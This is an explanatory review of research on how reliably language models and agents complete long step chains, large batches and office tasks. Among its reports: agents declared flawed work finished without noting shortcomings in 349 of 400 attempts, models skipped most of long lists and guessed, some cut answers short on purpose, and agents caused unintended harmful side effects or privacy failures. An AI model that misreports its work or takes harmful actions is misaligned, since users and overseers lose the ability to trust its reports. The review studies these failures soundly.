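Three months before the running-sum paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about long chains of steps. It tested reasoning models on four puzzles and reported that their accuracy collapses to almost zero once the puzzles exceed a certain size.

The best-known example is the Tower of Hanoi. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another with the help of a third, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. A short rule determines every move, so adding a disk roughly doubles the number of moves without making any of them harder. The models had to list every move, and a single illegal move made the solution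 wrong.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini solved the small Tower of Hanoi puzzles but began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Carelessness alone didn't seem to explain this. The models wrote less reasoning as they neared the puzzle size at which they failed, even though they had plenty of room to write more. They also failed at about the same size when the prompt included the solution algorithm.

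Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the test in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus. At about ten tokens per move, a model limited to 64,000 tokens cannot write out the moves for much more than 12 disks. Some models also cut their answers short on purpose, saying that the pattern continues and that they would stop "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of a list of all 32,767 moves. They nearly always got it right, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

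The other objection concerned River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. Apple had included unsolvable puzzles, with six or more pairs and a boat for three, and had marked the models wrong for failing to solve them.

The objection about River Crossing was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those puzzles in a revised version. They pointed out that models already failed with three pairs, where 11 crossings are enough. The objection about output limits is much weaker. A solution for eight disks needs only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen conceded in a revision that the collapse came well before any limit, arguing instead that models stop early even when they have room to continue. But Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move with eight disks typically came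 around move 40 of 255, and stopping early doesn't alone explain an illegal move at that point. Deliberate randomness in the output wasn't the cause either, since DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at eight disks with the randomness switched off.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, starting each time from the position it had reached, so that no single answer was long. It still struggled at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working in dialogue did worse, struggling from four disks upward and often moving disks back and forth without end. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, however, Gemini handled 100 pairs and about 200 moves with a boat for four. It had the most difficulty with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves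 work, so length alone evidently did not cause its failures on these puzzles.

In 2025, models couldn't follow the solution to a long Hanoi puzzle by hand for several hundred moves, but they could write a program that solved it. Their failure therefore doesn't show that they couldn't reason out the solution. Apple's team replied that letting models use programs would reveal nothing about their reasoning. That is fair for the team's purposes, but an employer would be happy to use the program. However, much clerical work, such as deciding which account an unusual invoice belongs to, can't be done by a short program, so the model has to carry out the steps itself.

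### A cliff instead of a slope

In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) offer an explanation of the collapse that doesn't involve reasoning. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 for the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle. They shuffled the disks' labels to rule out memorised solutions, and gave the models an exact rule for choosing which disk to move at each step. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew.

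In their account, each step should draw on only a few items in the context, but the model also gives a little weight to irrelevant ones. These small deviations build up as the context gets longer. They do no harm until they are large enough to tip the model from the right token to a wrong one. If the deviation can go in q independent directions and its typical size grows in proportion to the length c, the chance of an entirely correct output is

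accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

where r measures the noise and γ and Γ are the incomplete and complete gamma functions. For q = 2 this simplifies to 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). The table compares that curve, with r set to 0.0001 for illustration, with a constant risk per step chosen to give the same result at 100 steps.

| Length of chain | Constant risk per step | Accumulating noise |
|---|---|---|
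| 10 | 96% | almost 100% |
| 50 | 80% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 40% | 22% |

If the noise account is right, testers who assume a constant risk per step will underestimate how often a model fails on tasks longer than their trials. A tester who saw 98% success at 50 steps would expect about 96% at 100 steps but get 63%. The same assumption can overestimate failures on shorter tasks. A model that completes 2,000 steps 80% of the time may be more reliable over 100 steps than the constant-risk calculation for GPT-5 suggests.

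Raju and Netrapalli tested eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts and report that their formula fits nearly all the results well, while the constant-risk formula fits poorly. The exception was ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors were erratic. They suspect it used different methods for numbers of different lengths, and their formula did fit once they told the model which method to use. The good fit is only moderate evidence for their proposed mechanism, because they chose r and q separately for each model and task, and a curve with two adjustable numbers can take many shapes. But the early plateau and later fall in accuracy hold even if their explanation about attention is wrong.

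Newer models do better on puzzles, though unevenly. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on nine kinds of puzzle at increasing difficulty. On the Tower of Hanoi at level 4, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded, while the other four models, including GPT-5 Pro, collapsed. On logic puzzles, however, GPT-5 Pro was far ahead. The paper's definition of collapse includes answers that were incomplete when the token budget ran out, so Lawsen's objection about output limits could apply to some of these failures. Other researchers have gone past a million Hanoi moves by splitting the puzzle into single moves and voting on each, and *LEAD* (2026) also studies how to divide up such chains of moves.

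### Computing a hash through 196 tool calls

A model solving a puzzle has to keep track of the position, either internally or in its text. Office agents more often pass data from one program to another. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tests this by having the model compute an MD5 hash, a 32-character code that a standard procedure derives from a piece of text. The model can't guess the code or get it nearly right, because one wrong digit along the way scrambles the result.

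For a short text, the procedure mixes four large numbers in 64 rounds. In the basic version of the test, tools do all the arithmetic exactly. In each round the model calls one tool for the round's constants, another for an intermediate value, and a third to do the mixing. It must then reorder the four numbers and copy them correctly into the next calls. With two calls to start and two to finish, the procedure takes 2 + 64 × 3 + 2 = 196 calls in total.

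The model was gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in 2025 for anyone to download. On the hosting service Fireworks, 34 runs ended with a code, and 21 of those codes were right, which gives the 62% success rate that Pai and Xian report. Another 71 sessions on the same service produced no code, because the model got stuck in a loop or stopped early, or because the researchers abandoned a development run. If all 105 sessions count, the success rate is 20%. The two rates correspond to about 99.8% and 99.2% accuracy per call. Since the sessions come from a running log rather than a planned trial, the success rate for a finished version could lie anywhere between 20% and 62%. On a second service, Groq, the same model completed only two runs, both wrong.

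Pai and Xian mainly had to give the model back its own reasoning. Gpt-oss writes its reasoning in a separate channel, which some hosting services discard between calls. When the harness fed this text back at each turn, the model could carry the four numbers through all 196 calls. Without it, runs usually broke down within the first 12 to 24 calls. Moving the same text into the model's visible messages didn't help, so the model apparently needs the reasoning to be in the channel where it was trained to read it.

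This seems to conflict with the running-sum experiments, where reasoning models did well even though the set-up deleted their earlier reasoning. The most likely explanation is that the last visible answer in a running sum contains everything the model needs from earlier steps, while the MD5 test also requires it to know which round it is in and which number now goes where. That information may be written only in the model's earlier reasoning. A harness that clears old text to prevent self-conditioning therefore has to preserve the state of the job in some other form.

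In a harder version, Pai and Xian removed the exact programs and had a second copy of gpt-oss do the arithmetic. The second copy sometimes subtracted the wrong multiple when a sum grew too large, so they asked it three times and took the majority answer, which removed most of these errors. Almost all the remaining failures were the first model's mistakes in keeping track of the numbers. Correcting all the arithmetic did not fix a run in which that model had already copied a number into the wrong place.

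The most common new mistake was putting the four numbers in the wrong order. Another was jumping from round 39 to round 48, which happened in seven long runs, all of which failed. The eight skipped rounds are the second half of a block of 16, and independent slips would not cluster like that. A program can detect this mistake by counting calls, without knowing anything about the hash, because a run that skips eight rounds makes 24 calls too few.

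### Scores from late 2026

The running-sum, planted-mistake and MD5 scores all come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to how many dependent steps the strongest models of late 2026 can complete. The closest recent evidence comes from harder tasks. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026), published in November, tests models on long command-line tasks divided into segments that the model has to pass in order. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 88% of the segments it reached and completed all six segments in 47% of runs. The corresponding figures for GLM-5.3-Flash, the weakest of the six models, were 74% and 16%.

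The 88% average is defined as the per-segment rate that reproduces the final result, so these figures necessarily fit the p^n formula (0.88^6 is 46%). The fit is therefore not evidence that the risk is constant or that mistakes are independent. The 88% also isn't comparable with GPT-5's 99.99% on the running sum, because a segment is a substantial piece of technical work and a step in the sum is one addition.

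## Can a model handle hundreds or thousands of separate items?

An office with a batch of invoices can send the model one per call, with the same instructions each time, or paste 200 into one prompt and ask for 200 entries back. In a shared prompt, even independent items can interfere with one another.

People usually put many items in one prompt to save money, as *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* (2026) explains, because the items then share one copy of the instructions. Suppose the instructions take 900 tokens and each invoice takes 100. Sending one invoice per prompt uses 1,000 input tokens per invoice, sending 25 uses 136, and sending 100 uses 109. Nearly all the saving comes from going from 1 to 25 invoices per prompt. Sharing a prompt is different from using the "batch" services that AI companies sell, as *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial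 APIs* (2026) stresses. Those services accept thousands of requests together but leave each prompt unchanged.

### Totals over 2 to 2,000 items

In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026), Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados gave 16 models prompts containing between 2 and 2,000 items and asked one question about the whole set. The eight tasks included counting the positive film reviews, the paragraphs in English, the odd numbers, and the passages in which "apple" means the company. To make sure the items were easy on their own, the researchers first tested up to 2,500 per task one at a time and kept only those that every model in a comparison group got right. An answer counted as a success only if the total was exactly right.

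Success rates fell slightly as sets grew from 20 to 100 items, and noticeably beyond 200. With 1,000 items, no model got more than 40% of the totals right, and with 2,000, every model was below 20%. Across all tasks and sizes, GPT-5 averaged 82% success, Gemini 3.1 Pro 80% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 60%. On small sets, models did worst at solving short arithmetic problems and adding up the answers, the task most like totalling invoices. It was the only task where average success dropped below 60% before sets reached 50 items.

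More items also mean more text, so the researchers tried to separate the two effects. They padded each item with irrelevant sentences about green grass and blue sky, which raised the average item length from 136 tokens to 326, but success hardly changed. They also assembled sets of unusually long and unusually short items. Across all sets, success had a rank correlation of −0.61 with the number of items and −0.37 with the length of the text. Among sets with the same number of items, the correlation with length was close to zero.

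This is good evidence that item count matters more than length in these tasks, but the padding was easy to ignore because each piece began and ended with a label calling it irrelevant. The small print on an invoice has no such label. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) found that length does matter when a model has to find and count up to 20 target items in a passage of up to 20,000 tokens. Reasoning before answering helped a great deal, but accuracy still fell when a long passage contained many targets. The paper gives the chance of correctly counting N targets as (1 − γ_L)^N, which is p^n again, but with an error rate γ_L that depends on the length L of the text.

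Chen and colleagues asked 12 open or low-cost models to list an answer for every item before giving the total, to see how the totals went wrong. Some runs misjudged items, while others judged every item correctly but miscounted. Beyond 100 items, runs that made both errors accounted for roughly 25% to 45% of the failures. Unreadable output rose to nearly 30% at 2,000 items. Models left items out in 171 of 4,620 runs, almost always in sets of 500 or more, and suggested splitting the work into smaller groups in only 27 of those 171.

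A program can catch unreadable output and missing items by checking the format and counting the entries, but these checks won't catch a wrong total. The experiment's limit of 20,000 output tokens probably also caused some of the failures in the largest sets, because it leaves only ten tokens per item in a set of 2,000.

### Tweets in groups of up to 1,000

*Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (Pipal, Vogel and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Zurich, reached a much more encouraging conclusion. The researchers had eight models label 3,962 tweets about content moderation, giving them 1 to 1,000 tweets per prompt. Depending on the tweet, the models judged whether it was relevant, whether it presented moderation as a problem or a solution, what stance it took on a US law, and what its topic was. Two trained assistants had already labelled the tweets, and the researchers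 measured how often the models matched the final human labels.

With 100 tweets per prompt, six of the eight models were within 2 percentage points of their accuracy on single tweets, and costs fell by about 84%. Claude Haiku 4.5 never lost more than 1.1 points, even with 1,000 tweets, while the Google and Alibaba models lost 3 to 4 points with 1,000. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano lost 27 to 36 points with 250 or more tweets, partly because much of their output was unreadable.

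When classifying tweets by topic, several models became *more* accurate with more tweets per prompt, possibly because seeing many tweets together clarifies the boundaries between categories. *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) found something similar with two older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In more than half of its set-ups, some larger batch was more accurate than one text per call, though performance declined markedly near 1,000 texts.

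Pipal and colleagues also varied the number of questions per tweet. Going from one question to 25 lowered the scores of seven of the models by 1.6 to 6.1 points. When they padded a four-question prompt with background text to match the length of the 25-question prompt, the models did as well as they had with the short four-question prompt. As in the Cardiff experiment, the amount of work affected performance more than the amount of text.

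No number of items per prompt is safe for every model and task. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* reports that putting ten texts in each prompt changed average scores very little, but that GPT-5.5 returned unusable output for 68% of the items in one task with long instructions. In *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting*, three Qwen3 models kept their accuracy as prompts included more items, then lost it abruptly somewhere between 1 and 64 items.

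### How much does exact scoring explain?

The Cardiff study scored an exact total, while the Zurich study averaged scores over items. That difference alone can give the same performance a very high or very low score. The table shows the chance of getting every item in a set right if mistakes are independent.

| Items in the set | 99% accuracy per item | 99.9% accuracy per item |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 98% |
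| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 200 | 13% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |
| 2,000 | almost 0% | 14% |

The right-hand column closely resembles the Cardiff results, declining slightly up to 100 items, then falling below 40% at 1,000 and below 20% at 2,000. A model could therefore produce that drop while making only one mistake per 1,000 items, which the Zurich study would have recorded as a loss of a tenth of a point. A model that got 98% of items right in groups of 100 would score very well in the Zurich study but would complete only 13% of its groups without a mistake.

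A model is a little more likely to get a count right than the table indicates, because errors can cancel. If a model is 99% accurate on 200 reviews, half of them positive, it has a 13% chance of judging every review correctly but about a 31% chance of reporting the right number of positive reviews. Errors in sums of money almost never cancel exactly.

The item-by-item answers from Cardiff suggest that exact scoring is not the whole explanation for the failures. If accuracy had stayed at 99.9%, a failed run of 2,000 items would contain 2.3 wrong items on average, and shorter failed runs would contain fewer. The actual averages were 5.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 10 for GPT-5 Nano, 50 for DeepSeek R1 and 117 for Grok 4 Fast. Since no run had more than 2,000 items, Grok 4 Fast got at least about 6% of the items in its failed runs wrong, even though models answered nearly all of those items correctly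 one at a time.

Exact scoring therefore explains much of the contrast between the two headlines, but accuracy per item also fell, by roughly as much as in the Zurich study. A loss of 3 to 4 points with 1,000 tweets is 30 to 40 extra mistakes, which is in the same range as the failed runs of several Cardiff models. The remaining difference is that the Cardiff models had to count as well as judge, while the Zurich models only had to return their labels.

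Whether a 2-point loss is acceptable depends on the work. Pipal and colleagues compare it with the disagreement among human coders, who differed on 6% to 21% of the tweets. A researcher estimating the share of hostile tweets can accept that loss. In an accounts office with a 1% error rate, the same loss would triple the number of mistakes, from 10 invoices in 1,000 to 30.

The form of the answer matters too. In the Zurich study, models had to return a plain list of labels in the order of the tweets. If a model skips one tweet, every later label shifts by one place, so a single mistake affects items that should be independent. For invoices, asking for the invoice number beside each entry prevents this.

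### Where an item stands in the list

The Cardiff group followed up with an easier question in *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, October 2026). They gave 15 models 2,000 items, 1,100 with one label and 900 with the other, and asked only which label was more common. A model that judged each item with 90% accuracy and counted correctly would be wrong about once in a billion attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82% of the time and GPT-5.4 nano 58%.

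The researchers tested the same items in seven arrangements. Excluding two models that rarely finished, the gap between a model's best and worst arrangement ranged from 40 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to about 90 for Gemma 4 26B and Llama 4 Maverick. Models generally did best when all the majority items came first, and more than half did worst when those items were in the middle. Some of each gap is luck, because the researchers picked the best and worst arrangements after seeing the results. With about 30 runs per arrangement, chance alone would produce a gap of about 20 points, but not 40 to 90.

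The reasoning that four of the models wrote out suggests that they skipped part of the list. In 72% of the wrong answers examined, the reasoning covered items from the start of the list and usually stopped within the first 200. On one run, gpt-oss-120b classified ten items, found five of each kind, and guessed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash labelled the first 500, found that the two labels alternated, briefly checked the last hundred, and answered that there was a tie. Written reasoning can leave out things that influenced the answer, so it doesn't prove that the models ignored the rest of the list, but the errors are the kind that skipping items would cause.

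Telling models to process every item, or to work in groups and add up the results, did not reliably help. Raising the output limit for one model, Qwen3.6-35B, from 20,000 tokens to 100,000 cut unfinished answers from 34% to 1%. But the finished answers were no more accurate, at about 75%, and the gap between arrangements was still 50 points.

This seems to contradict the earlier Cardiff study, in which Chen and colleagues shuffled the items twice and found that order made little difference. Those were random shuffles, however, and the new arrangements mostly grouped the items into blocks. Imagine a model that reads only the first 200 of the 2,000 items and reports the more common label among them:

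| Arrangement | How often the model names the right label |
|---|---|
| Majority items first | always |
| Random order | about 92% |
| Majority items last | never |

This model is about as likely to succeed on one random shuffle as on another, so comparing shuffles cannot reveal that it skips items. It would also almost never produce an exact total, whatever the order. We would therefore expect both Cardiff findings from models that skip part of a long list. Office piles are usually grouped, with one supplier's invoices together or the credit notes at the end, so a test on shuffled invoices could make a model look more reliable than it will be on the real pile.

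The effect was smaller but still visible with as few as 100 items. The models' written reasoning covered nearly all the items in sets of 100 or 200, but fewer than a fifth in sets of 2,000.

### Counting across long documents

Long-context tests used to consist mostly of finding a few facts in a large text, unlike bulk work, where every item matters. The best models now find those facts almost perfectly. The programmer Simon Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on OpenAI's eight-needle retrieval test with 256,000 to 512,000 tokens of text, and 96.3% with up to a million.

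*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests this by stringing together short texts, such as phone messages and news headlines, each with a date and a user number. The model must say how many texts belong in a category, which users wrote most of them, or how the mix changed after a certain date. A numerical answer that is off by d scores 0.75^d, so a miss by one scores 0.75 and a miss by ten about 0.06. This rule is stricter than averaging over items and more lenient than the Cardiff scoring.

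Most of the texts take about 50 tokens, so 8,000 tokens hold around 150 of them and 128,000 tokens around 2,400.

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91 | 82 | 62 |
| GPT-5 | 86 | 76 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74 | 56 | 48 |
| GPT-5.2 | 62 | 47 | 23 |

GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5 mainly because it refused more questions. With 256,000 tokens, it attempted 32% of the questions and GPT-5 attempted 83%, though GPT-5.2 was right slightly more often when it did answer. At the same length, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no answer to 64% of the questions because it reasoned until it reached its output limit.

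Bertsch and colleagues then wrote the correct category beside every text, so the models only had to find the relevant texts and count them. Scores rose by 0.8 to 10.9 points. Misjudging individual items therefore caused only a small part of the models' difficulty, and most of it came from keeping track of so many items.

More recent models do better, but they still score well below their results on retrieval. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) found that GPT-5.4's performance began to decline beyond about 40,000 tokens, or roughly 800 short texts. *LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 50 of the questions at 128,000 tokens, and the model scored 64% when it read the text directly. With so few questions, the margin of error is about 13 points, so this is not a clear improvement on Gemini 3 Pro.

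The same model scored 86% with a simple harness that put the text in a file and let the model search it and run programs on it. The cost per question fell from 69 cents to 22. Three other harnesses scored between 70% and 78%, and all cost more than direct reading. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 59% with direct reading, 72% with a coding agent, and 81% when the agent could also hand pieces of the text to copies of itself.

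Bertsch and colleagues point out that a system could label each text in a separate call and let an ordinary program add up the labels. They kept the test because people who upload a large file and ask a question about it rarely divide the work that way. A harness can divide the work for them. In *LCM* (2026), the main model names a file and writes one instruction. The software then calls a model for each record and requires every answer in a fixed format.

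### What one call per item leaves

With one invoice per call, the order of the invoices no longer matters, the model can't stop reading after 200, and a program does the adding. The model also doesn't see its own earlier mistakes, which removes the self-conditioning found in long chains. Pipal and colleagues estimate that 400,000 separate calls to a mid-priced model, enough to label 100,000 tweets on four questions, cost only about $337. An invoice is longer than a tweet, but the money saved by putting several items in one prompt matters much more to someone with millions of texts than to an office with 1,000 invoices.

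Processing each item in a separate call brings the error rate back to the single-item rate, which is still above zero. The models that the Cardiff researchers kept for comparison solved between 93.7% and 99.5% of simple addition and subtraction problems one at a time, or made between 5 and 63 mistakes per 1,000. These figures include the problems that the researchers later discarded because some models got them wrong.

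The program that distributes the items can also fail. *PEEK* (2026) gives the example of an agent whose code divided 388 items into ten groups of 30 and never processed the other 88, though every answer it did produce could have been right. Comparing the number of results with the number of items before using the total would catch this error.

Some mistakes show up only when items are compared. A model that processes one invoice at a time can't detect that a supplier has sent the same invoice twice, or that this month's electricity bill is ten times last month's. Catching these mistakes requires a separate check, which a program can often do by comparing invoice numbers and amounts.

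Separate calls also lack the independence that the formulas assume, because they share a model and instructions. Suppose the instructions are to record "the amount", meaning the amount before tax, but the model takes it to mean the total payable. It will then record the wrong figure for every taxed invoice. Taking the majority answer from three calls won't help if all three misread the rule in the same way.

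A mistake that affects every invoice is easy to find because it shows up in the first few entries. A misread rule for an uncommon kind of item is harder to catch. If 20 of the 1,000 documents are credit notes and the model books them all as charges, a clerk who checks 50 entries at random has more than a one-in-three chance of seeing none of them. Checking a few entries of each kind would expose the mistake.

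## How well do AI agents do ordinary office work?

In late 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 98% on a set of short spreadsheet and document jobs and 47% on a set of everyday requests in a cluttered folder. Either figure alone would mislead an office planning to use the agent. Tests that involve keeping running sums or labelling tweets leave out much of what separates these two sets of tasks. In an office, the agent also has to find the right file, work out what the request leaves unsaid, and avoid doing damage.

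### Short jobs in Excel, Word and PowerPoint

Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes the cleanest test, a set of 52 tasks in the browser versions of Microsoft's office programs. The agent gets a short brief and some files, edits the files and saves them. In the article's example, the agent is asked to fill in the June total in cell C5 of a list of supplies. A fixed program then checks that C5 shows 200 and that the other cells haven't changed. The program scores each item separately, so an agent can get partial credit.

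The agent works only from screenshots. It clicks at coordinates and sends keystrokes, and it has no direct access to the document's text. Most tasks allow 120 turns and two hours, with 50 more turns if the agent has to deliver a second file.

GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97%. Most of their lost points came from two tasks that involve following a drawn line. On the other 50 tasks, Opus scored 100%, Astra 99.9%, Terra 99.6% and Sol 99.5%. Artificial Analysis tried several ways to make the tasks harder but found none that was fair and still separated the best models on browser use.

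Most of the remaining mistakes come from misreading the screen. Artificial Analysis audited the points lost by seven models and attributed 48% to 100% of each model's losses to reading errors. Five of the models, including Opus, Terra and Sol, lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving.

Agents do better when they are given the file itself instead of viewing it in a browser. When Artificial Analysis replaced the browser with tools for running code and viewing images, the top models scored 2 to 3 points higher, which brought them close to a perfect score. At its listed costs per attempt, the switch would cut the cost of 1,000 such tasks from about $2,900 to $940 with Opus, and from about $170 to $87 with Terra. Code won't help as much with a scanned invoice, because the file is itself an image.

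For four of the models, 29% to 54% of the losses were on items that the model got wrong on every attempt. Artificial Analysis concludes that retries don't help much, because failures tend to recur. But the rest of the losses, roughly half to 70%, were on items that the model got right at least once, so comparing two or three attempts would expose a good share of the mistakes.

The agents rarely warned of shortcomings in their work. The prompt told them to finish once they believed the work was complete. In 349 of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation.

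It is fair to call the skill of operating the programs "solved", but 52 tasks are too few to show that the error rate is low enough for bulk work. Each task also starts from the supplied files, so the test wouldn't reveal damage that builds up when an agent edits the same document repeatedly.

### Changing records in business systems

Much clerical work consists of small changes to a database, such as moving a meeting, answering an email or updating a customer's record. WorkBench, a benchmark from 2024, has 690 tasks of this kind. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) describes a simulated office with a calendar of 300 events, an inbox of 500 emails, 200 customers, 300 project tasks and 500 records of website visits. The agent has 26 tools for reading and changing this data. A program compares the final state of the databases with the correct one, so the agent can take any route and correct its mistakes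 before it finishes.

The best agent in 2024, built on GPT-4, completed 43% of the WorkBench tasks. gentic.news reports that Claude Opus 4.8 completed 89% in June 2026. The share of tasks on which the agent did unintended harm fell from 26% to 2.5%. *WorkBench Revisited* corrected faults in the original scoring, answers and prompts, so some of the rise in completed tasks may come from a fairer test, but a gain of 46 points is probably too large for the corrections to explain most of it.

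At the June 2026 rates, an agent given 1,000 requests like these would fail to complete about 110 correctly and cause some harmful side effect in 25. Those 25 may well do more harm than the other failures, because someone can easily book a meeting the agent failed to book but can't unsend an email to the wrong customer.

Agents score lower in larger software systems. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA, in which agents operate simulated business software with 164 database tables and 512 tools, and many actions are irreversible. Database queries check the outcome of each task. Claude Fable 5 scored highest with 51%, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash with 50% and GPT-5.5 with 47%.

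That is 38 points below the WorkBench score, even though both tests check the result in a database and the models are from about the same time. The size of the system probably explains some of the difference. An agent with 512 tools has far more ways to choose wrongly than one with 26, and it can't experiment safely if it can't undo its actions.

### Everyday requests in a messy folder

In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 tasks modelled on more than ten million requests people had made to personal AI assistants. They grouped the requests by meaning, wrote a scenario for each coherent group, and had developers build a realistic workspace around it, with emails, spreadsheets, receipts, chat logs and saved web pages. A typical request is 43 words long, and a typical workspace holds 188 files. Some files are out of date, and some workspaces contain phishing emails.

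Ten tasks have automatic tests. For the other 90, a language model checks the result against a list of yes-or-no criteria, typically seven or eight per task. Slightly more than half of the criteria concern safety, such as not revealing private information in a reply. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion.

The results published in December cover 84,600 attempts by 19 models in five harnesses, with three settings for how much the model reasons and three attempts at each task. GPT-6 Astra passed most often, at 62.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 at 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol at 61.4%. The average pass rate over all attempts was 42.9%. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 47.0% and reached 52.9% at its highest reasoning setting.

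One task was to pick a restaurant that everyone in a group could reach, afford and eat at. A saved listing showed one place as open, but an email mentioned a private party there that evening. Another restaurant had a table free, but at a more distant branch. The agent also had to name the files that settled the budget and timing. Agents chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts but passed in only 220. In 518 attempts, they failed only because they didn't name the required files.

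Whether that is too harsh depends on the work. Someone going out to dinner may not care which file the budget came from, but an accounts department would, because an auditor needs to trace each entry to its invoice.

Agents failed at least one safety criterion in 17.1% of all attempts. Even among attempts that met every correctness criterion, 11.2% failed at least one safety criterion. In one task, 340 of 846 attempts failed a criterion about a freight payment. Koc and colleagues stress that such figures don't count payments actually made, since an agent can fail by leaving out a required check or piece of evidence.

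GPT-6.1 Sol graded the attempts, although it was also one of the models tested. When human annotators marked a sample of individual criteria without seeing its verdicts, they disagreed with 16 of its 80 fails and 12 of its 198 passes. Each task has seven or eight criteria, so errors at those rates could cause many attempts to be wrongly passed or failed, and nobody compared whole-task grades with human ones. The annotators agreed with only 10 of the 17 safety fails in the sample, so the true rate of safety failures may be lower than 17.1%.

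Scores also depended on the harness, the software surrounding the model. GPT-6 Astra passed 55.4% of attempts in one harness and 65.3% in another. Among the five best models, switching harness typically changed the score by about 10 points, while the best and worst of the five in the same harness typically differed by about 8. An office choosing between leading models should therefore test the harness as carefully as the model. Price varied even more. GPT-6.1 Sol cost about $0.19 per attempt and GPT-6 Astra cost $1.10, for almost the same pass rate.

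### The same request, several times

On ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra passed all three attempts on 48.8% of tasks, failed all three on 24.9%, and passed one or two on the rest. If every attempt had had the same 62.5% chance of passing, it would have passed all three on only 24% of tasks. Many of its failures were therefore concentrated in particular tasks.

Artificial Analysis reports a stronger version of this pattern on AA-AnalystAgent, which has 80 analysis tasks and gives models five attempts at each. GPT-6.2 Astra solved 62.5% of the tasks on all five attempts, the best result for any model. Since no model averaged more than 71.3% on single attempts, GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts at most tasks must have nearly all succeeded or nearly all failed.

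Inkling 2 Mini, a much less consistent model, averaged 71.0% on single attempts and solved 91.3% of the tasks at least once. It can't have solved more than 62.5% on every attempt, so it must have solved at least 23 of the 80 tasks on some attempts but not others. On single attempts, it does about as well as GPT-6.2 Astra or better, but its failures are much harder to predict.

### From one hour to a whole day

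OSWorld 2.0 tests agents on desktop tasks that take about an hour. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) explains that messages arrive while the agent is working, some of the information it needs is not visible, and it may have to interact with the user. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model needs about 40 minutes for each task and scores 72.6%, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol needed about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%. These times come from simulations of the models' speed.

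These are still single tasks, whereas a clerk usually has several jobs open at once. In Microsoft's *CORPGEN advances AI agents for real work*, the share of tasks that three agent systems completed fell from 16.7% to 8.7% when the number of concurrent tasks rose from 12 to 46. Both rates are far below what the best agents of late 2026 achieve on other tests, so the decline is more informative than the rates themselves. The agents did finish more tasks in total, about four out of 46 compared with two out of 12, but they also left about 42 unfinished instead of ten.

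*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) is the most complete simulation of a working day. It has 56 simulated companies, each with nine business systems, a handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. Over a nine-hour simulated day, the agent has to carry out routine duties according to company procedure and advance a project that involves several departments. The agent can't do some parts of the project itself, so it has to ask colleagues and follow up. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), the handbook has 29 documents, and new tasks and events can arrive during the day.

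Programs check the business outcomes, the deadlines and a list of prohibited actions. A day counts as solved only if the agent completes every required duty and does nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 39 of the 56 days (69.6%), and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 31 (55.4%). Thirteen of the 18 models tested solved less than 20%.

With only 56 days, the margin of error for Fable 5.2 runs from about 57% to 80%, but it is still clearly ahead of most of the field. The large gap could come from a modest difference in how reliably models do each duty. If, for illustration, each day contained 20 independent duties, a model that solved 70% of days would get about 98% of the duties right, and one that solved 20% would get about 92%. The weaker model would seem quite competent to anyone who watched it handle only two or three requests.

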